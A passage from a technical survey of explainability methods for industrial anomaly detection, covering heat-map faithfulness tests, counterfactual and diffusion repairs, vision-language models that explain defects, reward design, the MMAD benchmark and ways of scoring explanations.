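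| Retrained head's attention | 0.896 | 0.002 |

The two maps that an inspector would find convincing reflected the decision no more accurately than the one that missed the defect. Training a map to look right improved its appearance but had no measurable effect on how faithfully it reflected the decision.

The correlations are weaker evidence than the test with all the defect blocks. If a scratch crosses three blocks, replacing one leaves two, and the verdict may barely change. The single-block changes are also too noisy for any map to correlate strongly with them. Used as a map, they scored only 0.630, and on a subset of 150 images they came close to chance when Lee filled the blocks by blurring or by inpainting, in which software paints in a plausible surface.

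The study is also limited to one family of models, and Lee ran the replacement tests only on MVTec AD, whose photographs may have been in the backbone's training data. Replacing a single defect block had a clear effect on average over the images but not across products, and for cables and grids the effect was in the opposite direction. The tests also can't rule out that the model reacts to any foreign pattern, harmless or not. Lee did fix the hypotheses and controls before running each experiment, although two follow-ups came after a review of the first results.

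A plant that wants to know where an anomaly is can get a better location from PatchCore. With sixteen normal photographs, PatchCore's map scored 0.979 on the same images and took 0.01 seconds, compared with about 40 seconds for Lee's block replacement. If the plant runs PatchCore next to Clef-flash, the map may show the inspector where the scratch is, but it explains only PatchCore's score and is not evidence of what Clef-flash reacted to.

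### Replacing sound with its reconstruction

A plant without a suitable normal example can let the detector supply the fill. Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, did this with recordings of an industrial wood planer, on which boards sometimes break or get stuck. They turned each ten-second recording into a spectrogram, an image of how loud each frequency is at each moment, and scored it by how badly an autoencoder rebuilt it. To test a heat map, they replaced the highlighted stretches with the autoencoder's own reconstruction and scored the recording again:

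faithfulness = 1 − (new error / original error), or 0 if this is negative

If the error falls from 10 to 4, the faithfulness is 0.6. If it stays at 10, the highlighted stretches were irrelevant to the score.

The team compared six kinds of map and two ways of training the autoencoder. In ordinary training, the network rebuilt whole spectrograms. In masked training, it filled in small missing patches covering 30% of each spectrogram. Masked training made detection slightly worse, with an average AUROC of 0.864 against 0.885 over five runs, a difference well within the variation between runs. But it made all six kinds of map more faithful. The maps also agreed better with the stretches experts had marked, with a best F-score of 0.63 against 0.55. The plain map of reconstruction errors was the most faithful at strict thresholds, and Grad-CAM did worst overall.

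The error map was likely to do well because the score is the reconstruction error. A map of the largest errors therefore picks out the largest parts of the score, which the test then replaces. The result confirms that maps from inside the score calculation are hard to beat, but the test favours them. One version of the test also replaced only the seconds that overlapped with the experts' marks, so it measured correctness as well as faithfulness. The test included no comparison with randomly chosen stretches, like Lee's 3.4%, and the experts marked only 46 recordings, leaving out those in which the fault was hard to hear.

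### Counterfactuals

Replacing a region until the verdict changes already produces a crude counterfactual. Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, define one more exactly. For a detector φ that gives an image x a score between 0 and 1, a counterfactual x̄ satisfies

φ(x̄) ≈ 0 and ‖x̄ − x‖₁ ≤ ε

The second condition limits the total change in the pixels to a small amount ε. Without it, any picture of a good part would qualify.

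They train a network, the generator, to produce such images. It receives the anomalous image, a target score and a version number, and its training balances several demands:

- the detector should give the new image the target score, which is 0 for a counterfactual;
- a second network, trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, should take it for real;
- an image that already has the target score should come back unchanged, and the generator should be able to turn a counterfactual back into the original;
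- a third network should be able to recognise which version it is looking at.

There are several versions because an anomaly can often become normal in more than one way. In one experiment, an image of a handwritten digit counted as normal if the digit was pink or was a 1. A green 7 could therefore become normal by turning pink or by changing into a green 1, and a single counterfactual would show only one of the two conditions the detector had learned.

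Heat maps also fall short here. When the normal images were red digits and ones, FCDD's map highlighted the strokes that distinguish a seven from a one, but did not show that the colour was wrong too. The counterfactuals showed both. The comparison is not quite fair, since FCDD is a separate detector from those the generator was explaining, but heat maps do have this limitation. If a bottle cap is the wrong shade of blue, a heat map can only highlight the whole cap.

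Liznerski and colleagues tested whether the detector scored the counterfactuals as normal by calculating the AUROC between the anomaly scores of the counterfactuals and those of real normal images. A value of 0.5 or less means that the detector scored the counterfactuals as no more anomalous than the real images. For one of the strongest detectors, the AUROC was 0.475 on small photographs of everyday objects, 0.502 on traffic signs and 0.556 on coloured digits. It was 0.720 on plain digits and 0.691 on larger photographs, so the detector still scored some of those counterfactuals as abnormal. The team suspects that the requirement to produce distinct versions causes this where there are few ways of being normal.

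Some counterfactuals exposed weaknesses in the detectors. With ships as the normal class, two detectors relied more on the water than on the ship. They gave low anomaly scores to pictures in which the background had changed but the object often still resembled the original anomaly.

None of the main experiments used factory images. Liznerski and colleagues also tried the method on MVTec AD and obtained convincing pictures of defect-free parts, but found that these gave little insight because a detector's behaviour is less puzzling when the anomaly is a visible defect. This view may be too optimistic, since a counterfactual that smoothed the wood grain but left the hole would have immediately exposed the flaw in one of Kauffmann and colleagues' detectors.

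### Repairing only the flagged region

Ji, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *AR-Pro*, designed a method for defects. It works with detectors whose score is a sum of scores for single pixels, possibly plus a term for the whole image, which includes many reconstruction detectors. They first mark the pixels with unusually high scores and then look for a repair that meets four conditions:

- the total score falls;
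- the unmarked area stays similar to the original;
- the score of the marked area falls;
- the score of the unmarked area doesn't rise by more than a small tolerance.

Suppose a part scores 5, with 4 from the marked area and 1 from the rest. If the tolerance is 0.3, a repair that scores 0.5 in the marked area and 1.2 in the rest meets the conditions on the scores. A repair that scores 4.1 and 0.2 lowers the total to 4.3 but fails because the marked area's score has risen.

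A diffusion model produces the repair by starting with random noise and removing it step by step until a picture of a good part remains. At every step, AR-Pro copies the unmarked area back from the original photograph and nudges the new pixels towards meeting the conditions. For every product in VisA and MVTec AD, at least 96% of the repairs scored as normal. Without the copying and nudging, none of the repaired capsules in VisA or grids in MVTec AD scored as normal. The large gain in similarity is less impressive because Ji and colleagues measured similarity in the same area that the method copies.

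One unguided repair reversed the orientation of a circuit board, and another removed the label "FC-75" from a component. An inspector might conclude that the detector had flagged the label as anomalous, when the diffusion model had failed to reproduce it. AR-Pro prevents such changes outside the marked area, but inside it the diffusion model still fills in whatever was common in its training pictures. If a scratch crosses a serial number, the repair may show a clean surface with an invented number.

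An explanation can also fail because the detector is weak. An earlier version of *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) reports that for one poor detector, the generator sometimes returned the anomaly nearly unchanged. The detector had given the anomaly a low score, so there was nothing to correct. For a better detector, the generator sometimes changed both the colour and the digit when changing one would have been enough.

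The owner of a detector can find out which changes in a counterfactual affect the score, and which the generator made for other reasons, by undoing them one at a time. For the scratched metal nut that the detector flagged because of glare, a counterfactual might remove both the scratch and the glare. If restoring the scratch left the score low but restoring the glare raised it above the threshold, the owner could conclude that the generator removed the scratch only because good nuts rarely have one. This is a replacement test that uses the counterfactual as the fill. It takes only a few more runs of the detector, and every counterfactual should be tested this way before it goes into an audit file.

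### Showing the nearest normal part

A plant already has photographs of good parts, so it can display the most similar one instead of using the generator. Users of the Marantz dashboard found such a picture very helpful. A real photograph also cannot contain an invented serial number.

The most similar photograph of a normal product also differs from the inspected item in ways unrelated to the defect. Two good pieces of wood differ in grain everywhere, so the inspector has to work out which of the many differences matters. If a product has several permitted variants, the photograph may show a different one. The comparison works best for rigid parts that always lie in the same position, such as circuit boards.

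The picture may also be unrelated to the score. PatchCore matches each patch to its nearest stored vector, and the vectors matched to neighbouring patches may come from different photographs. If the software records the photograph and position each stored vector came from, it can show the inspector the two patches whose distance became the score. That comparison is faithful to the detector, though it may still be unclear why the network places the two patches far apart.

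### When there is no region to point at

All these methods rely on the anomaly having a specific location in the picture. If a screw is missing from a fixed position on a housing, a heat map can highlight the empty hole. But if a bag should contain two screws and contains only one, every pixel may look normal, and people outlining the defect for an overlap test have no obvious place to draw.

An object count works better here. The system in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* names the type of object whose count is most abnormal, gives the observed and normal counts, and outlines the objects it found. Its explanations matched the labeled anomaly type, logical or structural, for 73.8% of anomalies on average. The paper treats this agreement as evidence of faithfulness, but it measures correctness. A better argument for faithfulness is that the explanations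 reuse the detection scores.

Counterfactuals also work poorly for missing objects. The second screw could lie anywhere in the bag, so many counterfactuals are equally good, and the screw's position in any one of them is arbitrary. AR-Pro can redraw only the pixels that the detector's map marks, so if the map marks nothing where a screw could go, the repaired bag will still contain one screw. An inspector at the packing table can check "one screw, normally two" more easily than any picture.

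## Producing reasons in words

A program that counts objects can report "one screw, normally two" because a programmer wrote the sentence template in advance. A system needs a language model to describe defects that nobody listed beforehand. The model writes one word or word fragment at a time, based on its input and what it has written so far. Its text will read smoothly whether or not it is related to the anomaly score, so it matters how the system ties the text to its decision.

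AnomalyGPT was one of the first such systems for factories. In *AnomalyGPT* (2023), Gu, Zhu and colleagues objected that most existing detectors gave only anomaly scores and needed someone to set the threshold by hand. Their system answered in sentences, pointed to the anomaly and took follow-up questions. In the published version of the paper (2024), they report an accuracy of 86.1% on MVTec AD with one normal example.

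The complaint about missing descriptions was fair, but a written answer still relies on a threshold. A model that answers "yes" or "no" gives each word a probability, and choosing the more likely word amounts to using a threshold that nobody picked for the product. Clef-flash missed many more defective parts at its default threshold than at one set from thirty good parts. Some later systems went back to scores. *IADGPT* (2025), for example, describes one that calculates an anomaly score from the probabilities behind its written answer.

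AnomalyGPT is now mainly of historical interest. *MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a benchmark of 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 product photographs. Its average accuracy was 36.5%, compared with 28.6% for guessing. The paper attributes the low score to training on a fixed question-and-answer format, which left the model unable to handle most other questions.

### A detector that passes hints to a language model

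AnomalyGPT and Myriad (2023) combine an ordinary detector with a language model. For the pump housing with a scratch across its sealing face, the detector would produce a heat map with a bright stripe where the scratch is. The language model would receive this map with the photograph and a question, and write, "Yes, there is a scratch on the sealing face."

The word "scratch" comes from the language model, since a detector trained only on good parts has no names for defects. The language model uses the map only as a hint, so its description can disagree with the detector's result. If the bright stripe were a reflection, the language model might label it correctly or might label it a scratch. If the detector missed the scratch, the language model might still identify it.

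Jiang and colleagues tested whether such hints help by drawing boxes on photographs and asking InternVL2-40B, a general vision-language model, about the marked photographs. The boxes came from PatchCore, AnomalyCLIP (a detector that compares images with general descriptions of normal and damaged objects) or the correct outlines of the defects.

| Source of the box | Verdict correct | Defect type correct | Location correct |
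|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 63.8% | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| PatchCore | 54.3% | 51.7% | 53.9% |
| AnomalyCLIP | 58.0% | 51.2% | 55.6% |
| Correct outline | 73.9% | 58.7% | 74.2% |

The language model's verdicts got worse when it was given the detectors' boxes. Jiang and colleagues point out that a detector also produces a map for a part with no defect, so the language model receives a highlighted region and labels it a defect. Even with correct boxes, it got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong.

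Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAD*, found much the same with a different language model. AnomalyCLIP's heat map lowered the accuracy of the language model's verdicts from 55.9% to 47.9%, while correct boxes raised it to 70.6%. The researchers suspect that a hint also draws the model's attention away from the rest of the part. AnomalyGPT and Myriad train the language model to use such hints, which neither test did, so those systems may work better with a poor map.

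Suppressing the map for good parts requires a threshold, and AnomalyGPT was supposed to remove the need to set one. *EAGLE* (2026) describes a system that estimates its threshold from the scores of training images. The estimate was less reliable on MVTec LOCO, whose scores did not follow the assumed distribution. On that dataset's logical anomalies, the language model also did slightly better without the detector's hints.

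### One model, trained on written explanations

Other systems use a single vision-language model, with no separate detector. The model takes a photograph of the housing and writes both the verdict and the reason: "Yes. Scratch, sealing face, upper left." General models are trained on few close-up photographs of machined parts, so developers usually train them further.

One way to get a model to give reasons in words is fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model to make it more likely to write a given set of example texts. For *IAD-R1*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) needed examples that reason to a verdict. They gave another vision-language model each photograph with the defect highlighted, the defect's type and location, and a normal photograph for comparison. That model described the difference, a further step condensed the description into a line of reasoning, and people removed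 the poor examples.

On six datasets not used for training, a model with 0.5 billion parameters had a balanced accuracy of 50.7% before fine-tuning, close to guessing. Fine-tuning on photographs with bare answers raised this to 50.9%, while fine-tuning on the same photographs with explanations raised it to 82.7%. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 67.7%, 68.4% and 85.9%. The explanations also contained the type and location of each defect, so the gain may come from those labels as much as from the reasoning.

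The reasons in the training set were written with the answer already known. A model trained on them learns what a justification looks like, but its verdict may depend on something other than the reasons it gives.

*Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (Yeh, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents Anomaly-LR, a system that does part of its reasoning without words. The model first writes a short description of the whole image. It then feeds its own internal vectors back in as input for eight steps before it answers. It was trained to reproduce the vectors of the defective region during these steps. An inspector can't read them, so the stated reason leaves out whatever they contribute.

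Adding wordless steps to written reasoning seems to contribute little on MMAD. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.1% before training, 87.0% after training with written reasoning only, and 87.1% after training with both. With the wordless steps alone, it reached 84.0%. Most of the improvement probably came from practice on questions of this kind, since the training used about a fifth of MMAD's photographs.

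### Rewards for the verdict and the format

After fine-tuning, many developers add reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a formula gives each answer points. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. In IAD-R1, a defective part can earn four points:

- 1 for using the required format, with separate fields for the reasoning, place, type and verdict;
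- 1 for the right verdict;
- 1 for a place that falls in the right cell of a 3 by 3 grid;
- up to 1 for the type, with partial credit for related terms.

Suppose the model writes three answers about the scratched housing, all in the right format and with the right verdict. The first also gives the right location and type of defect and earns 4 points. The second gives the right type but the wrong location and earns 3. The third gets both wrong and earns 2. The average is 3, so training makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the third less likely.

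Li and colleagues call the point for format a "consistency" reward, but the program that awards it only checks the structure of the output. No part of the formula evaluates the reasoning, so an answer whose reasoning was about a reflection would also earn 4 points if it then gave "upper left", "scratch" and "yes".

The extra rewards still improved the verdicts. When Li and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, the 7-billion-parameter model's balanced accuracy fell to 78.5%, from 85.9% after fine-tuning. With all four rewards, it was 86.1%. Other models gained more, including a 3-billion-parameter model that rose from 73.1% to 77.4%.

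Zhao and colleagues also reward the format, the marked region and the answer. Their system averaged 69.8% on MMAD with fine-tuning alone, 55.7% with reinforcement learning alone and 79.1% with both. Reinforcement learning works best on a model that already produces reasonable answers, since it can only reinforce answers the model writes.

### Tying the words to a map

A sentence about a scratch is easier to check if the same model also shows where the scratch is. OmniAD writes the location as text before it starts to reason. It divides the photograph into a 24 by 24 grid of patches and lists only the abnormal ones, combining neighbours in the same row into a range. If the scratch crosses eight patches of one row, the model might write the equivalent of "row 7, patches 5 to 12". It then writes its reasoning and answer with this list in its context.

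The list can influence the answer, but the two don't have to agree. Zhao and colleagues report that OmniAD judged 91.1% of photographs correctly on average across four datasets, apparently by whether it had marked any region. On MMAD, which takes its photographs from the same four datasets, the larger version of OmniAD was right only 68.8% of the time when asked whether the part had a defect. If the two figures describe the same model, its marks and its stated verdicts must often have disagreed. A version trained without the marking step averaged 77.4% on MMAD, only 1.7 points less than the full system, so most answers didn't need the marks.

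Zhou, Rehm and colleagues (2026), in *GenAU*, connect words and pixels inside the model. After its written answer, the model always produces two special markers, one for "defect" and one for "normal". Each marker has an internal vector, and the system measures how similar every patch of the photograph is to each of them. With d for a patch's similarity to the defect marker and n for its similarity to the normal one,

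defect probability = e^(20d) / (e^(20d) + e^(20n))

A patch on the scratch with d = 0.3 and n = 0.2 gets a probability of about 0.88. The system repeats this calculation with features from several layers and adds up the results to make the map. To get the anomaly score, it rescales the map's highest value and the odds the model gives to "defect" in its written answer, then averages them.

GenAU's score includes the written verdict by design. Adding the verdict to the map raised AUROC on VisA only slightly, from 0.853 to 0.876. The description of the defect does not directly enter the formula. The model produces both markers regardless of what it has written, so it can write "no defect" even when the map shows a bright spot.

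Training GenAU to discuss defects as well as detect them made it less accurate, lowering its AUROC on VisA from 0.876 to 0.847. It also did poorly on missing and misplaced components, where it has no information about what should be there.

Other systems link the two differently. IADGPT makes its map from the attention between image patches and words such as "defect", and trains that attention to match the marked defects. In Lee's experiments with Clef-flash, training an attention map to match the defects didn't make it reflect the decision, so IADGPT's map may not reflect its decision either. *MOPDA* (2026) bases its map partly on the model's final written judgment, so the map may repeat a mistake in the judgment instead of exposing it.

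### Seven kinds of question

MMAD is the usual test for these models. Its photographs cover 38 kinds of product and come from MVTec AD, MVTec LOCO, VisA and GoodsAD, the last of which is a collection of packaged goods. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, wrote the questions from photographs with the defects highlighted in red, and 26 people spent over 200 hours checking the questions.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures for people come from Jiang and colleagues, and those for Anomaly-LR come from Yeh and colleagues. The results for the two general models come from *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning* (2026).

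| Subtask | Question | Experts | Other people | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Anomaly-LR, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly discrimination | Is there a defect? | 95.2 | 86.9 | 83.1 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| Defect classification | What type is it? | 75.0 | 66.3 | 73.9 | 67.4 | 82.7 |
| Defect localization | Where is it? | 92.3 | 85.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 81.6 |
| Defect description | What does it look like? | 83.3 | 71.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 89.3 |
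| Defect analysis | What effect could it have? | 94.2 | 81.5 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 89.4 |
| Object classification | What is the product? | 86.1 | 89.6 | 94.9 | 94.0 | 98.1 |
| Object analysis | How is it built, and what does it do? | 80.4 | 69.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 93.4 |
| Average | | 86.7 | 78.7 | 81.2 | 77.7 | 87.1 |

Anomaly-LR has a slightly higher average than the experts, but only because of the two subtasks about the product itself, which an inspector rarely needs to ask about. On the five subtasks about defects, the experts average 88.0% and Anomaly-LR 83.7%. It trails them most in judging whether there is a defect.

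The comparison with people is rough. The participants were three anomaly detection researchers, who served as the experts, and five other people. They answered a sample of 177 questions, about 25 per subtask, so one question can move a subtask's percentage by several points. The general models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier than inspection. A question about the type of a defect implies that there is one, and the right answer is among the options. MMAD scores each question separately, so a model could answer that the housing has no defect, then correctly choose "scratch" when asked for the type, and still get credit for the second answer. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises the format as unlike the open questions that come up in real inspection.

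### What the specification adds

Suppose two customers order the same pump housing. One customer's drawing forbids any scratch on the sealing face, while the other's allows scratches up to 0.1 mm deep because that customer uses a thick rubber gasket. A scratch 0.08 mm deep violates the first specification but not the second. A model given only the photograph gets the same input in both cases, so it cannot give both customers the right answer.

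*Customizing Visual-Language Foundation Models for Multi-modal Anomaly Detection and Reasoning* (2024) proposed putting rules for what counts as an anomaly into the model's instructions. Most later systems instead look up background notes, a method called retrieval. Reason-IAD, the system from *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning*, compares the photograph with a list of product names, picks the closest matches, and copies the notes on those products into the model's input. The notes describe the normal product and its typical defects.

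Reason-IAD also adjusts some internal vectors while the model works on a question, to make the model more certain of its answer. The adjustment rewards certainty whether or not the answer is right, so assigning 95% to "acceptable" receives the same reward as assigning 95% to "defective".

Notes of this kind mainly help a model name the defect. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the notes raised the accuracy of defect classification by 17 to 20 percentage points. The accuracy of the verdict rose by 5.6 points for one model and changed by less than 2 points in either direction for the others. The notes summarise the same datasets that supply the test photographs, so they indicate which defects to expect. A plant's notes on a new product would be less complete.

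A photograph of a normal part helps more with the verdict. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models be Guided to Improve Industrial Anomaly Detection?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Echo, a system of several "expert" modules with no separate anomaly detector. Echo looks up a similar photograph of a normal part and product notes, and a vision-language model uses them to decide. Removing the photograph lowered verdict accuracy from 83.2% to 78.7%, and removing the notes lowered defect classification accuracy from 67.6% to 63.6%.

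Chen and colleagues say that general models lack knowledge of defect tolerances, but Echo's notes come from MMAD, which describes defects and good examples. A note that scratches can cause leaks doesn't establish whether a 0.08 mm scratch is acceptable.

Giving the model the drawing's limits as text replaces a vague question with specific ones, and if the drawing changes, the plant can edit the text without retraining the model. The model can check the first customer's sealing face from a photograph, because any scratch there is forbidden. On the outer surfaces, where scratches up to 0.05 mm deep are allowed, it also needs a depth measurement. Without one, the output should mark the case as undecided, because a confident statement about the depth would be a guess.

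A checklist can make the link between rule and verdict explicit. In *LogicQA* (2025), a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions about each part, and the software calls the part anomalous if any answer is "no". The model generates the questions from normal images, but a plant could write them from the part's drawing, such as "Is the sealing face free of scratches?" A question answered "no" is then both the stated reason for the verdict and its basis. It doesn't show what in the photograph led to that answer, and the model could have mistaken a hair for a scratch.

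### A language model that only reports

In the strictest arrangement, the language model has no influence on the verdict. Suppose an operator confirms that the line on the housing is a scratch, a gauge measures its depth as 0.083 mm, and a simple program compares it with the drawing and determines that the housing breaks the specification. The language model receives this decision and the evidence, and writes: "Scratch across the sealing face, 0.08 mm deep. The drawing allows none there. Check whether the face can be milled."

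Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested this arrangement on sensor readings from a simulated tank and a simulated heated vessel. When a reading departs from normal, the process may have changed, the instrument may be faulty, or something may have corrupted the value on its way to the control room. Conventional detectors choose among these causes or leave the case undetermined. A language model then explains the decision, and a program checks its text against six rules:

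- the reply has the required format;
- it names the cause that the detectors chose;
- every number in it occurs in the evidence, apart from rounding;
- the check it recommends next belongs to that cause;
- no sentence asserts a different cause;
- the explanation has at most 80 words.

The rule on numbers allows a difference of half a unit in the last digit written. For the housing, "0.08 mm" would pass because it differs from 0.083 by 0.003, less than the permitted 0.005, but "0.09 mm" would fail. If a reply breaks any rule, or the language model doesn't respond, the operator gets a standard text that the program fills in from the evidence.

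Four language models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each explained 260 incidents. One model was run in two software frameworks, which brought the total to 1,300 explanations. Only four explanations broke the rules, each because of a missing bracket, though many of the others were correct but uninformative. The smallest model quoted a measurement in 14% of its explanations and the largest in 65%, but the largest took about 15 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.23 seconds for the smallest.

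The rules can't catch every error. Klymenko read 50 of the accepted explanations and rated 46 as faithful to the decision and its evidence. Five contained a claim that the evidence didn't support. For example, some described growing noise in a signal as a constant error. Two explanations said a reading had been stuck for 40 seconds, when that was the time between the first alarm and the decision. The number passed the rule because it appeared in the evidence.

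The detectors chose the right cause in 234 of the 260 incidents. The rules required explanations to repeat the detector's choice, so in the other 26 incidents every accepted explanation gave the wrong cause, even if it was faithful to the detector.

Klymenko also asked the language models to find the cause themselves. With the detectors' evidence but not their decision, the models were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors. With only the raw readings, they were right in 5% to 41%. Two models blamed the instrument in almost every case. The largest model did no better than the smallest when both had the evidence.

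They would also have been poor at correcting the detectors. The model that did best with the evidence found the true cause in 9 of the 26 incidents that the detectors got wrong, but it disagreed with the detectors in 89 of the 234 that they got right. Letting it overrule them would have reduced the number of correct decisions from 234 to 154.

These results support separating the decision from the wording when a plant has good detectors and small language models. The evidence is weaker for the strongest current models, which Klymenko did not test, and for photographs. The incidents were simulated, and Klymenko designed the detectors and the benchmark and was the only person to rate the explanations. The rules would still be useful with a better language model, because the program enforces them whichever model writes the text. For photographs of parts, however, a detector or a person would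 first have to establish that the line is a scratch, since a distance from the nearest normal patch gives the language model very little to report.

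## Checking whether a stated reason is right and whether it drove the decision

Klymenko's program could check each explanation because the evidence was a short list of numbers and the decision was recorded. A sentence about a photograph is harder to check. The reason "scratch, upper left" was true of the metal nut and agreed with the verdict, but the detector had flagged the nut because of glare. Truth, agreement with the verdict and influence on the verdict therefore need separate tests.

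### Comparing the words with the marked defect

The simplest test compares the reason with what people have already recorded about the defect. AnomalyJev, the scoring program by Wang and colleagues, automates this. A small language model is given the explanation but not the photograph, and answers 15 fixed questions, such as whether the explanation claims a defect, which type it names, and whether it places the defect in each cell of a 3 by 3 grid. The model picks from listed options instead of writing text. A fixed rule then compares the verdict, type and location with the dataset's annotations. The location counts as right if any claimed cell overlaps the marked defect.

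The rule produces two scores, one for correctness, which the paper calls "faithfulness", and one for completeness. For a defective part with one known type and place, the paper's weights give

correctness = v × (1 − 0.5a − 0.25b)

completeness = v × (0.5 + 0.25c)

Here v is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value of a is 1 if at least one stated detail is wrong, b is 1 if both details are wrong, and c is the number of details that are right. For a good part, both scores equal v. The table applies the formulas to a part with a scratch at the top left.

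| Answer | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| "Scratch, top left" | 1 | 1 |
| "Scratch" | 1 | 0.75 |
| "Defective" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Dent, top left" | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| "Dent, bottom right" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "No defect" | 0 | 0 |

Neither correctness nor completeness is safe to use alone. A model can avoid losing correctness by never naming a detail, and it can raise its completeness by always guessing, because completeness doesn't penalize wrong details. Adding the two scores gives a better incentive. If the rest of the answer is right, naming the type raises the total by 0.25 when the name is right and lowers it by 0.5 when it is wrong, so naming it raises the expected total only if the name is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

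The team scored 11,586 explanations of photographs from MVTec AD and MVTec LOCO. Eleven models wrote the explanations, of which five specialise in anomalies and six are general. The specialised models averaged 0.503 for correctness and 0.543 for completeness, compared with 0.439 and 0.514 for the general models. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with so few models only a large difference could have reached significance. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a general model, scored highest for completeness.

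AnomalyGPT ranked first for correctness, largely because its formulaic answers seldom contain a detail that the program can mark wrong. They often give the number of anomalies, which the program doesn't check.

The models had more difficulty describing logical anomalies, such as missing parts. Their completeness scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.49 on MVTec LOCO and from 0.50 to 0.75 on MVTec AD.

To validate the scores, two researchers rated 440 of the explanations for correctness and 220 for completeness. AnomalyJev's scores had rank correlations of 0.940 and 0.935 with their correctness ratings, and 0.890 and 0.826 with their completeness ratings. These figures somewhat overstate how well the program performs. Both raters are authors of the paper, and their written instructions used much the same logic as the formulas. Half of the 440 explanations were about good parts, for which only the verdict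 counts, and a score based on the verdict alone would have reached a correlation of 0.871. On structural defects, where the details matter, AnomalyJev's correlation for correctness was 0.715.

The program also can't interpret a position such as "on the cap", because it doesn't know where the cap is in the photograph. It is of little use for a dataset that labels parts only as good or defective. For the pump housing, the position would need to be a surface rather than a grid cell, because the drawing distinguishes the sealing face from the outer surfaces and both may lie in the same cell. A plant could add a question about the surface if its records contain the answer. It would then have to compare the new scores with its own inspectors' ratings, as Wang and colleagues recommend for any new domain.

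### Word overlap and language-model judges

Older measures compare an explanation with a reference sentence. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares words by their similarity in a language model. These measures work poorly for inspection because changing one word can make an explanation wrong. "There is a scratch at the top left" shares seven of its eight words with "There is a dent at the top left", and also with "There is no scratch at the top left".

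The system in *O-VAD* (Yuan, Long and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults in videos of industrial processes, such as tightening a screw, by tracking how each object changes. When the team switched off the tracking, the system called every screw video normal and so missed every fault. But its BERTScore rose from 0.784 to 0.936 because it now wrote fluent descriptions of normal operation.

Many researchers instead ask a language model to grade explanations. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o grade reports by three systems on ten videos, and had five people with experience in industrial vision or robotics rate the same reports. The table shows average grades out of 5 for two of the systems. Qwen3-VL-32B is a general vision-language model.

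| Question | Grader | O-VAD | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the verdict right? | GPT-4o | 4.60 | 2.60 |
| Is the verdict right? | People | 4.98 | 2.70 |
| Is the explanation complete? | GPT-4o | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Is the explanation complete? | People | 4.58 | 3.36 |
| Is the explanation free of invented content? | GPT-4o | 3.90 | 4.90 |

GPT-4o correctly judged that Qwen's verdicts were often wrong but still gave Qwen's explanations nearly full marks for containing nothing invented. The human raters preferred O-VAD's explanations on every question. Yuan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o rewarded polished prose, while the human raters marked down any explanation of a wrong verdict. The test used only ten videos, and the team was comparing its own system with others. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the effect may differ in size with newer judges.

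A judge's accuracy also depends on the information it is given. Wang and colleagues compared several evaluators with their two raters. The table gives the evaluators' rank correlations with one rater, and the results for the other were similar.

| Evaluator | What it receives | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Reference sentence | 0.205 | 0.124 |
| BERTScore | Reference sentence | 0.245 | 0.239 |
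| ROUGE-L | Reference sentence | 0.314 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Photograph, one-line instruction | 0.524 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Marked defect, its type, raters' instructions | 0.864 | 0.741 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Marked defect, its type, raters' instructions | 0.967 | 0.914 |
| AnomalyJev | Annotations, fixed rule | 0.940 | 0.890 |

The judge that saw only the photograph had to find the defect before it could grade a description of it. Telling Qwen3-VL-30B in words whether the part was defective, and in which grid cells, raised its correlation with the correctness ratings from 0.864 to 0.946. The instructions also affected this correlation, which fell to 0.909 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 when the team asked it for one grade of overall quality.

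A strong judge that is given the right answer is therefore at least as good as AnomalyJev, but it costs more. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Claude, cost $8.85 per 1,000 explanations, compared with $0.06 for AnomalyJev. A plant that flags 400 parts a day would pay about $3.50 a day for Gemini, so the price matters mainly to developers who score many versions of a model.

Both methods need annotations, which a part that has just come off the line doesn't have. A plant can use the methods to test a system on labelled parts before buying it, or to check the reasons the system gave earlier once inspectors have recorded what they found.

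### When the reason contradicts the verdict

A system might release the pump housing with the note "scratch across the sealing face". The note may be true, but it is a reason to reject the housing. Checking for such contradictions requires no annotations, so a plant can do it for every part. One of AnomalyJev's 15 questions is whether the explanation agrees with the model's stated verdict, but the answer doesn't count toward either score.

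The best figures on this come from outside factories. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Representation–Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, studied videos of violence, crime and street scenes. They compared three systems built on the same vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B:

- a small classifier reads the model's internal vectors and decides, while the model separately writes the explanation;
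- the unchanged model writes both the verdict and the explanation;
- an adjusted model writes both, after training that makes its verdict reflect its internal vectors better.

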